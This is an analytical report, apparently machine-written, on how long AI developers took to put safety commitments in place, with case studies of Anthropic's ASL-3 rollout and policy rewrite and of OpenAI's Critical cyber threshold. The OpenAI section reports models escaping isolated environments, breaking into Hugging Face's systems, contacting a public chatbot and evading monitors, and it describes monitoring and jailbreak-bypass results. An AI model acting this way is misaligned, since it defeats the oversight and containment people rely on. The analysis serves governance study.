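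The filter is a technical measure inside a single system, which delivers the model's answers to customers. The firm hasn't designed the filter yet, so software updates are not a good comparison. For the lower end of its estimate, the firm uses Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder, which took about 7.5 months from goal to completion. Anthropic judged its own success, so the firm adds a month for outsiders to attack the filter. For the upper end, the firm uses the cockpit doors, which took 18 months from the first meetings to the deadline. Airlines had almost four more months to get their doors certified, so the firm adds four months. The firm also sells the model through a cloud company that installs new safety software once a quarter, which could add up to three months.

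The access system is a rebuild across the organisation because the firm keeps weights on training computers, test machines, backups and a cloud supplier's servers, each with its own accounts and logs. The firm uses the 25 months that federal agencies took to secure their network devices as the lower end of its estimate. The upper end is harder to choose because nearly all the large banks needed more than nine years to fix their risk data, but one did it in less than four.

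The firm believes it is more like the fast bank, because it has never merged with another company and has few old systems. An optimistic adjustment like this needs evidence, so the firm first counts the places where someone could store a copy of the weights. It finds 60 and confirms that most of them already use the same login system, so it takes 48 months as the upper end. It then adds 14 months for its cloud supplier to change its own logs, which is how long some federal agencies had already waited for their email suppliers.

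| | Misuse filter | Access system |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Technical measure, not yet designed | Rebuild across the organisation |
| Comparable cases | 7.5 to 18 months | 25 to 48 months |
| Correction for testing | +1 to +4 months | None: the bank's rating came from its supervisor |
| Adjustment for suppliers | 0 to +3 months | 0 to +14 months |
| Estimate | About 9 to 25 months | About 25 to 62 months |

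The filter's estimate assumes that the firm can design a filter that determined users can't get round. If designing one turns out to be an unsolved research problem, the upper end of the estimate no longer holds. The access system's estimate depends less on research and more on how many storage places the firm has. If the firm had found hundreds with separate logins, it would have no good reason to expect to do better than most banks, and the upper end would be more than nine years.

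If the firm announced that both safeguards would be ready in 18 months, the forecast would be reasonable for the filter but far too optimistic for the access system. In the meantime, the firm could cut the number of employees allowed to copy the weights. This access limit might take days or weeks to put in place. Like the temporary cockpit locks, it would reduce the risk but would not speed up the permanent control.

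## Anthropic: one set of safeguards delivered, the next withdrawn

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, about 20 months after it first promised them. The next level of safeguards would have had to keep out hackers working for governments. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to wait until it had reached that level, partly because it doubted it could do so alone.

### Twenty months to ASL-3

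Anthropic's first policy, of 19 September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic says it defined the second and third levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards that would stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. A separate security standard covered theft of the model's weights.

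By the time of activation, Anthropic had put in place:

- input and output classifiers
- limits on outbound data, which cap how fast information can leave the systems that hold the weights
- two-person authorisation, so that no employee can get at the weights alone
- more than 100 security controls in all

The limits on outbound data work because model weights are very large files. A thief would need more than nine days to copy a terabyte of weights over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, which gives security staff that long to notice. Anthropic's October 2024 plan gives an idea of the other controls. Staff computers would run only approved software, the security team would plant fake model weights to catch intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices.

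Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the classifiers required work from many parts of the company. The research was relatively quick. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and update them as the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should be exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure that partners offering its models on other platforms used the same classifiers.

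Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own views of what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff from many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, some teams would have prioritised the work, others would not, and the filters would have been easy to get round. He helped to run the policy he is judging, but his account explains why a filter can take so long. Much of the work resembled a rebuild across the organisation, even though a filter looks like a technical measure inside one system.

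The 20 months are only an approximate lead time, since serious work on some parts may have begun well after September 2023. Anthropic also changed the target in October 2024, when it replaced its detailed ASL-3 requirements with a description of the results the safeguards had to achieve. Even so, the figure falls within the range of 9 to 25 months estimated from comparable cases for a misuse filter in the worked example.

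It is less clear that the safeguards worked reliably from May 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that people could still jailbreak basically every model with about ten hours of effort, though he said he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the question. Anthropic's own tests are stronger evidence. *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company's automated jailbreak finder, tried on eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, matched or beat the best bounty submission in all 24 combinations, taking 24 to 48 hours. Anthropic has not published how much dangerous detail these jailbreaks produced, but the result suggests that the filters could still be bypassed a year after activation.

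The filters also didn't cover everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company had disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The classifiers had been off for 11 months in contractors' chats with the models, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number of chats suggests. But Anthropic had met regularly about these filters for over a year and still missed a large gap in their coverage, much as federal agencies wrongly believed they had updated their Cisco firewalls.

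### The change eight days before activation

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could now meet the standard even if a skilled engineer with authorised access could steal the weights.

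Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that, at this level, the danger from weapons arises when many people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic considers this more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every request than through theft of the weights, which only a few employees would be able to carry out. For automated research, Anthropic was concerned about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

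On the charitable reading, Anthropic corrected a standard that was stricter than the danger warranted and cleared up confusion about what the standard required. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought they had to stop even sophisticated colleagues with access to the weights, while others thought the standard was lower. He believes Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without the limits on outbound data.

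Critics think Anthropic changed its requirements because it couldn't meet them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company changed them somewhat when they were inconvenient. Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from Karnofsky himself, who writes that protection against sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

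Both readings can be true. But Anthropic's reasons would have applied equally in October 2024, when it last revised the list of attackers the standard covered, so they don't explain why it made the change eight days before activation. The approaching deadline explains the timing better. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the wider standard, or its staff may have noticed the ambiguity only when they had to explain in writing to the board and the public how they had met the standard.

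Because of the amendment, the 20 months are the lead time for a standard that does not cover sophisticated insiders. The original standard would have taken longer, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer. An outsider who looked only at the 2023 promise and the 2025 announcement would have missed the difference.

### RAND's five security levels

The next step was security against governments. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale that grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker the protection would probably stop. Both Anthropic and its critics use this scale.

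| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
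| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, ASL-3 falls short of RAND's level 3 in at least that respect.

At level 5, a developer has to assume that the attacker can bribe staff, break into buildings and tamper with equipment before it arrives. RAND's proposals for the highest levels include training models on networks with no outside connection, and hardware that lets staff use a model but not read its weights. Such measures would affect nearly everything researchers do. A team that now installs new software in minutes might have to wait for someone to inspect it and carry it to the isolated network.

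RAND judged that level 5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this in February 2026 to show how hard its own later levels might be to meet. Karnofsky also cites the report and adds that measures strong enough to stop the best-resourced states seem incompatible with developing AI quickly, at least in the near term.

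The published time estimates are vague. Karnofsky writes that a pause could "potentially" last years. In May 2026, after initial discussions about how to build isolated networks, Anthropic was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. Neither estimate comes with a list of tasks and durations that an outsider could check.

RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" also doesn't show whether Anthropic could have kept its promise. GovAI equates the security standard in Anthropic's old ASL-4 with RAND's level 4, and Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt roughly level 4 once models can automate AI research. Level 4 may also be impossible to reach within two years, as Karnofsky believes, but that is his judgement, not RAND's.

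### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and draws on GovAI's analysis of the changes.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
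| ASL-3 | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Part of ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised but not clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate requirement |
| Planning | Safeguards tied to future levels | A public roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |
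| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

Anthropic had been loosening its promise to pause since 2023. According to GovAI, the first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, it can be the first to pass the threshold.

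The rewrite also took a long time. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, knew of early discussions in January 2025 that were widely accessible to staff. So when Anthropic reaffirmed its public commitment in May 2025, staff were already debating whether to give it up.

### Karnofsky's case for withdrawing the promise

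Karnofsky led the rewrite, and he starts his argument by comparing lead time with warning time. Staff generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once a model reached either of two thresholds, one for helping national weapons programmes and the other for dramatically accelerating AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing development or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. If he is right, the lead time was more than two years, the warning time was two years or less, and the shortfall could have lasted years.

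He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little. Some competitors close behind would have treated it as an opportunity. Governments probably wouldn't have taken it as a warning, because a developer can spend a long time unable to prove either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

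Karnofsky says the promise was also affecting the work. ASL-3 had given staff a demanding but reachable target, while the aims of ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Teams could pursue long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. He compares the teams to a runner who does better by trying to beat a personal record than the world record.

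Karnofsky's most serious charge is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would do it great harm and, he thought, bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but any developer that tests its own models and stands to lose from a delay would have the same conflict of interest.

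The argument about lead time is plausible, given how slowly banks and federal agencies rebuilt systems that run through a whole organisation. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had published a plan for level 4 security showing how long each part would take. Anthropic made its first dated commitment to list what extreme security would need, and to analyse its cost and timeline, in April 2026. That was more than two years after its first policy, and the company had already withdrawn the promise. A late start may therefore explain some of the shortfall, though Anthropic may have done earlier analysis that it didn't publish.

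### The criticism

Few of the critics dispute that Anthropic could not have met the old target. Habryka writes that he told people for years that Anthropic could not make itself secure against state-backed hackers, and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Anthropic employees told him the company was on track and he lacked the security experience to judge. He takes this as a sign that the company is poor at predicting how hard safety work will be, even in a well-understood field such as computer security. The episode also fits the planning fallacy, since an outsider who looked at how defenders usually fare against state hackers forecast the outcome better than the staff doing the work.

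The critics object more to how firmly Anthropic had made the promise. Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who told someone doubting the policy's clarity that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointed to the passage that committed Anthropic to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind. Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. Thomas goes further and says that he and others showed poor judgement in presenting the commitments as so firm.

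This matters for other pledges because people acted on this one. According to Mowshowitz, the promise to pause was a compromise that let people worried about AI accept that Anthropic kept building it. He approves of the company's honesty in changing the policy before having to break it. But he argues that Anthropic must still face the consequences of breaking a promise, which he thinks include less trust in any later commitment by Anthropic or other developers.

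Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative about the withdrawal at first but became more positive. They reason in their analysis that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third course because the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

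They still see several drawbacks. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and other companies may weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. They suggest Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or staff for the work on its roadmap, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on competitors or on solving open research problems.

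In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Chris Painter of METR read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk aren't keeping up with AI. Painter liked the emphasis on published risk reports and roadmaps, but worried that without a fixed point at which work stops, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether the roadmap can replace the promise as a source of pressure. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to be enough. He thinks ASL-3 got done mostly because everyone in the company knew it was a public goal that the leadership supported, and less because of the threat of a pause. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations creates the same fear of looking bad. In a second post, he concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about when to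 release a model.

### Four amendments and the first roadmap

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of the amendments changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified that the pace of progress in AI's overall capabilities has to double, not the productivity of researchers. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective training effort by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Version 3.4, from 8 July, added that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress from accelerating. That may be a sensible clarification, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

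The other changes mostly concern oversight. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In July it began to require a public, high-level description of what it redacts. It also restricted the full risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees. None of the four amendments restored the promise to pause, although version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause.

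The roadmap includes dates that outsiders can check. The table combines the archive of earlier goals with the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published on 19 October, but leaves out two policy papers that Anthropic added that day.

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
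| List what extreme security would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved by 30 September |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Done by 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour match the published principles for Claude, Anthropic's model | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
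| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added two areas |

Anthropic finished most of the early goals within about a week of their targets. Most resulted in a report, a plan or a prototype, which a small team can complete without changing how the rest of the company works. The three open goals involve larger changes, so whether Anthropic meets their target dates will be better evidence of how well it can estimate lead times.

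The company postponed only one goal, the inventory for extreme security, because it moved the staff to more general security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. That may have been the right choice, but it meant a delay of four and a half months to the work most likely to show how long high security takes to put in place.

At least part of the project seems to have been easier than Anthropic had expected before starting. By October, staff had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow their work, and had begun putting the controls on their list into production. Anthropic also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. These are different tasks, and running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing all research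 that way. The team also put other work ahead of physical security.

Anthropic's handling of the alignment goal is harder to assess. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most useful. Anthropic had met several parts of the goal, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routine use of one planned check of its training data, with good reason, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But a company that can retire a goal after its deadline can avoid ever recording a failure, which is why GovAI's point about self-assessment matters.

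### The threshold arrives

In its roadmap, Anthropic wrote that systems able to automate AI research were plausible "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold for automated AI research met on 10 November 2026, earlier than the roadmap had suggested. As Zinner notes, Anthropic's own uncertain assessment was that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. The declaration therefore concerns models it had yet to release.

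At that point, the central records and the automated investigations were due on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic finishes them on time, they will be in place about seven weeks after the declaration, or five and a half months late if models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considers plausible. The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold back a model during either period unless one of the two competitor situations applies. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky describes it, the company would have needed security against state-backed attackers by then, or would have had to stop.

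Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic declared the threshold met within nine months of removing the penalty for doing so. Under the old policy, when such a declaration threatened to stop its business, Anthropic might have kept finding reasons to delay. But it may now have an incentive to declare the threshold met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that news of the declaration came on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses the company of telling potential investors that AI able to build itself is its competitive advantage. If he is right, the declaration could help Anthropic sell shares.

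Outside review is the main check on such judgements. Once a model crosses this threshold, the policy requires an external review of any risk report that Anthropic has significantly redacted. METR had already examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with extensive access to private data. Development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026), which leaves less warning time before the next threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

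## OpenAI: what happened when a model reached the Critical cyber threshold

When Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar rule. The rule requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model at Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level. OpenAI first had to apply it in August 2026, when it found that Astra, a model it planned to release, might be able to carry out major cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding. Less than three weeks later, a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI stopped work.

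### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route.

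In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

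If many of its employees use a model rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) in addition to the usual requirements for that level.

When OpenAI issued its current framework in April 2025, it had not worked out what Critical safeguards would look like. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had "specified" them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. This promise is weaker than the requirement for safeguards during development, because a company can specify a safeguard long before building it. The update was also late, as OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra may have reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

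The framework also has a rule that should lengthen warning time. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal decision.

### Earlier warnings: biology and the first High cyber model

OpenAI had followed this rule fairly well in biology. On 18 June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and activated the matching safeguards at launch.

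OpenAI had started work on its safeguards before the 29 days between warning and release, so those days are not the full lead time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that in June it outlined steps it was already taking, including stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security controls. The safeguards and the product arrived together, as the framework required, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held the product back to finish the safeguards.

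OpenAI also gave notice before its models reached High in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on hacking exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, and that OpenAI warned some upcoming models might reach High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

Only six months after releasing its first High model, OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. If it had begun preparing for Critical at that first release, it would have had about six months' warning. OpenAI did strengthen its filters against hacking requests with each release from February on, but it paid much less attention to the security of its own research systems until July.

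### The timeline in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High in cybersecurity |
| May | The behaviour behind the July incident emerges in OpenAI's research systems |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts treating problems in those systems as a security incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
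| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| By the end of September | OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
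| 9 November | OpenAI announces a central system for stopping AI work |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its controls for research, internal use and release |

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

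The main cause of the incident was a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, so a model of roughly that size had already caused a serious incident before OpenAI found any model that might be Critical.

OpenAI could have started repairs earlier. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports, based on the company's technical report, that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI therefore gained no extra time to respond from those signs.

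OpenAI tested Astra over a few days, concluded on the evening of 6 August that it might be Critical, and announced this the next day. It took another 25 days to confirm the finding. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did far better than Sol. In assessments led by experts, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

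OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is what Karnofsky recommends when he proposes a buffer before the threshold. But we don't know when Astra gained these abilities, and it could have had them for some time before the August tests.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

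### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI mostly extended existing safeguards. The times in the table start from 5 July, when OpenAI began responding to the incident, because it has not published when it started work on each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Before 7 August | Time to put in place | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools | Partial | Wider coverage by 18 August, about six weeks | About 20% of the computing power monitored |
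| Isolated research systems | Existed, but failed in July | Ready for one large run by 28 August, under eight weeks; some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September | Two weeks without some training; many workloads paused until moved |
| Refusals and filters against hacking requests | In use and improving since February | Stronger version by 3 September | Blocks some legitimate security work |
| Restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions | New for Astra | In place at release | Delays access for defenders |
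| Monitoring of customers' tool use for misaligned actions | New for Astra | In place at release | "Significant" computing cost; interrupts some harmless tasks |
| No live internet access in any frontier training | Only for some training | Announced by 23 October, about 16 weeks | Not published |
| Central stop system | New | Announced 9 November, about 18 weeks | Not published |

Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider system. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning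 is available. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The 20 percent applies to inference, the computing used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights. If a training run needs 1,000 chips for inference, monitoring takes roughly another 200. OpenAI calls this an estimate and says the figure varies considerably between workloads. OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it has a lasting reason to look for cheaper monitoring.

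The isolated research systems took more work. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first, but on 18 August it reported that "a significant number" of workloads were still waiting to move and that its largest planned run was on hold.

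This partly explains how OpenAI could resume large-scale training within weeks, when comparable rebuilds took banks and federal agencies years. OpenAI switched off the risky work and restarted it piece by piece, so it did not have to secure every workload before restarting any of them. Limiting access made up for the slow parts of the rebuild, as temporary cockpit locks did for airlines. A bank doesn't have this option because it can't stop trading while it connects its databases.

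OpenAI's own tests suggest that the safeguards in Astra itself improved a great deal. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past the filters, which are a separate layer of protection. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none.

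However, monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Although Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, a developer can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will work as well on the next.

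### The September pause

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with its task. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

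OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring did detect the access, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. In August the company had announced a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. OpenAI had installed both the internet restriction and the shutdown, but neither worked when needed.

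OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By 1 October it had found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. It planned to start a fresh run with better alignment training rather than continue training the model involved. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, another model it had planned to release.

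The later controls address the failures in September more directly. OpenAI decided to end internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The central stop system, Control Room, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* page dates the system to 9 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and the models also stop if Control Room itself fails. The 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so they don't include the time staff need to judge an alert.

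By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all frontier inference in research and internal use. It was also using its strongest models to attack the barriers around its research systems, to find gaps before a model in another training run found them. A new model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily it can be monitored before staff can use it outside those barriers.

### How large was the shortfall?

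The length of the shortfall depends on when the safeguards began to work. If serious preparation for a Critical model began on 5 July, OpenAI had 33 days of warning before it announced that Astra might have reached the threshold.

| Possible date when the safeguards worked | Lead time | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August, when the large run restarted | 54 days | 21 days |
| 1 October, when the second pause ended | 88 days | 55 days |
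| 9 November, when OpenAI announced Control Room | 127 days | 94 days |

OpenAI's actions in August imply the first row, because OpenAI judged the new systems safe enough for a large run. The September failure makes the second or third row more plausible for the research safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards on the released product, which had different users and barriers.

All three lead times could be underestimates, because OpenAI could build on isolation and monitoring it already had. The shortfalls could also be underestimates, since Astra may have reached the threshold before August. Even so, the shortfalls are much smaller than the years-long one Karnofsky expected if Anthropic had tried to protect its weights from governments. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models and block misuse. It encrypted saved copies of Astra's weights but has not claimed that they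 are safe from the most capable states.

### A pledge kept, or safeguards that came too late?

There is good evidence that the pledge changed what OpenAI did. Without waiting to be sure, the company announced that a model might have reached the threshold. It also paused Astra work that did not meet its new requirements and accepted "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic, its main rival, did not pause, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI also based Astra's release on the strength of its safeguards rather than on its competitor clause, which Fortune (2025) reported extends even to Critical models.

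But the July incident seems to have contributed more to the pause than the threshold did. OpenAI stopped the first workloads because its models had broken into another company, and did so before evaluating Astra as possibly Critical. Without the incident, it would probably have had more repairs left to do on 7 August, and might not have known that its isolation was inadequate. The framework's rule to start work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold had not led OpenAI to find the gaps in the preceding months.

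*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the policy, pointed out that a developer that stops only when a model becomes Critical has already created a Critical model. It argued that the developer should stop earlier, if further development could plausibly cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. By the time the company tested Astra, the dangerous model already existed, and OpenAI still had to finish securing the systems running it.

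OpenAI probably kept its promise about release, since it delayed Astra, added safeguards and restricted the most dangerous functions first. It did less well on its promise about development. Some Astra work continued throughout August under controls that OpenAI was still building, and in September its research safeguards failed with a different model. It's hard to call this a clear breach, because the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI listed stricter controls on 7 August, and on 1 September it said they had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The framework doesn't make clear which of these steps, if either, ended the duty to halt.

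### What outsiders could check

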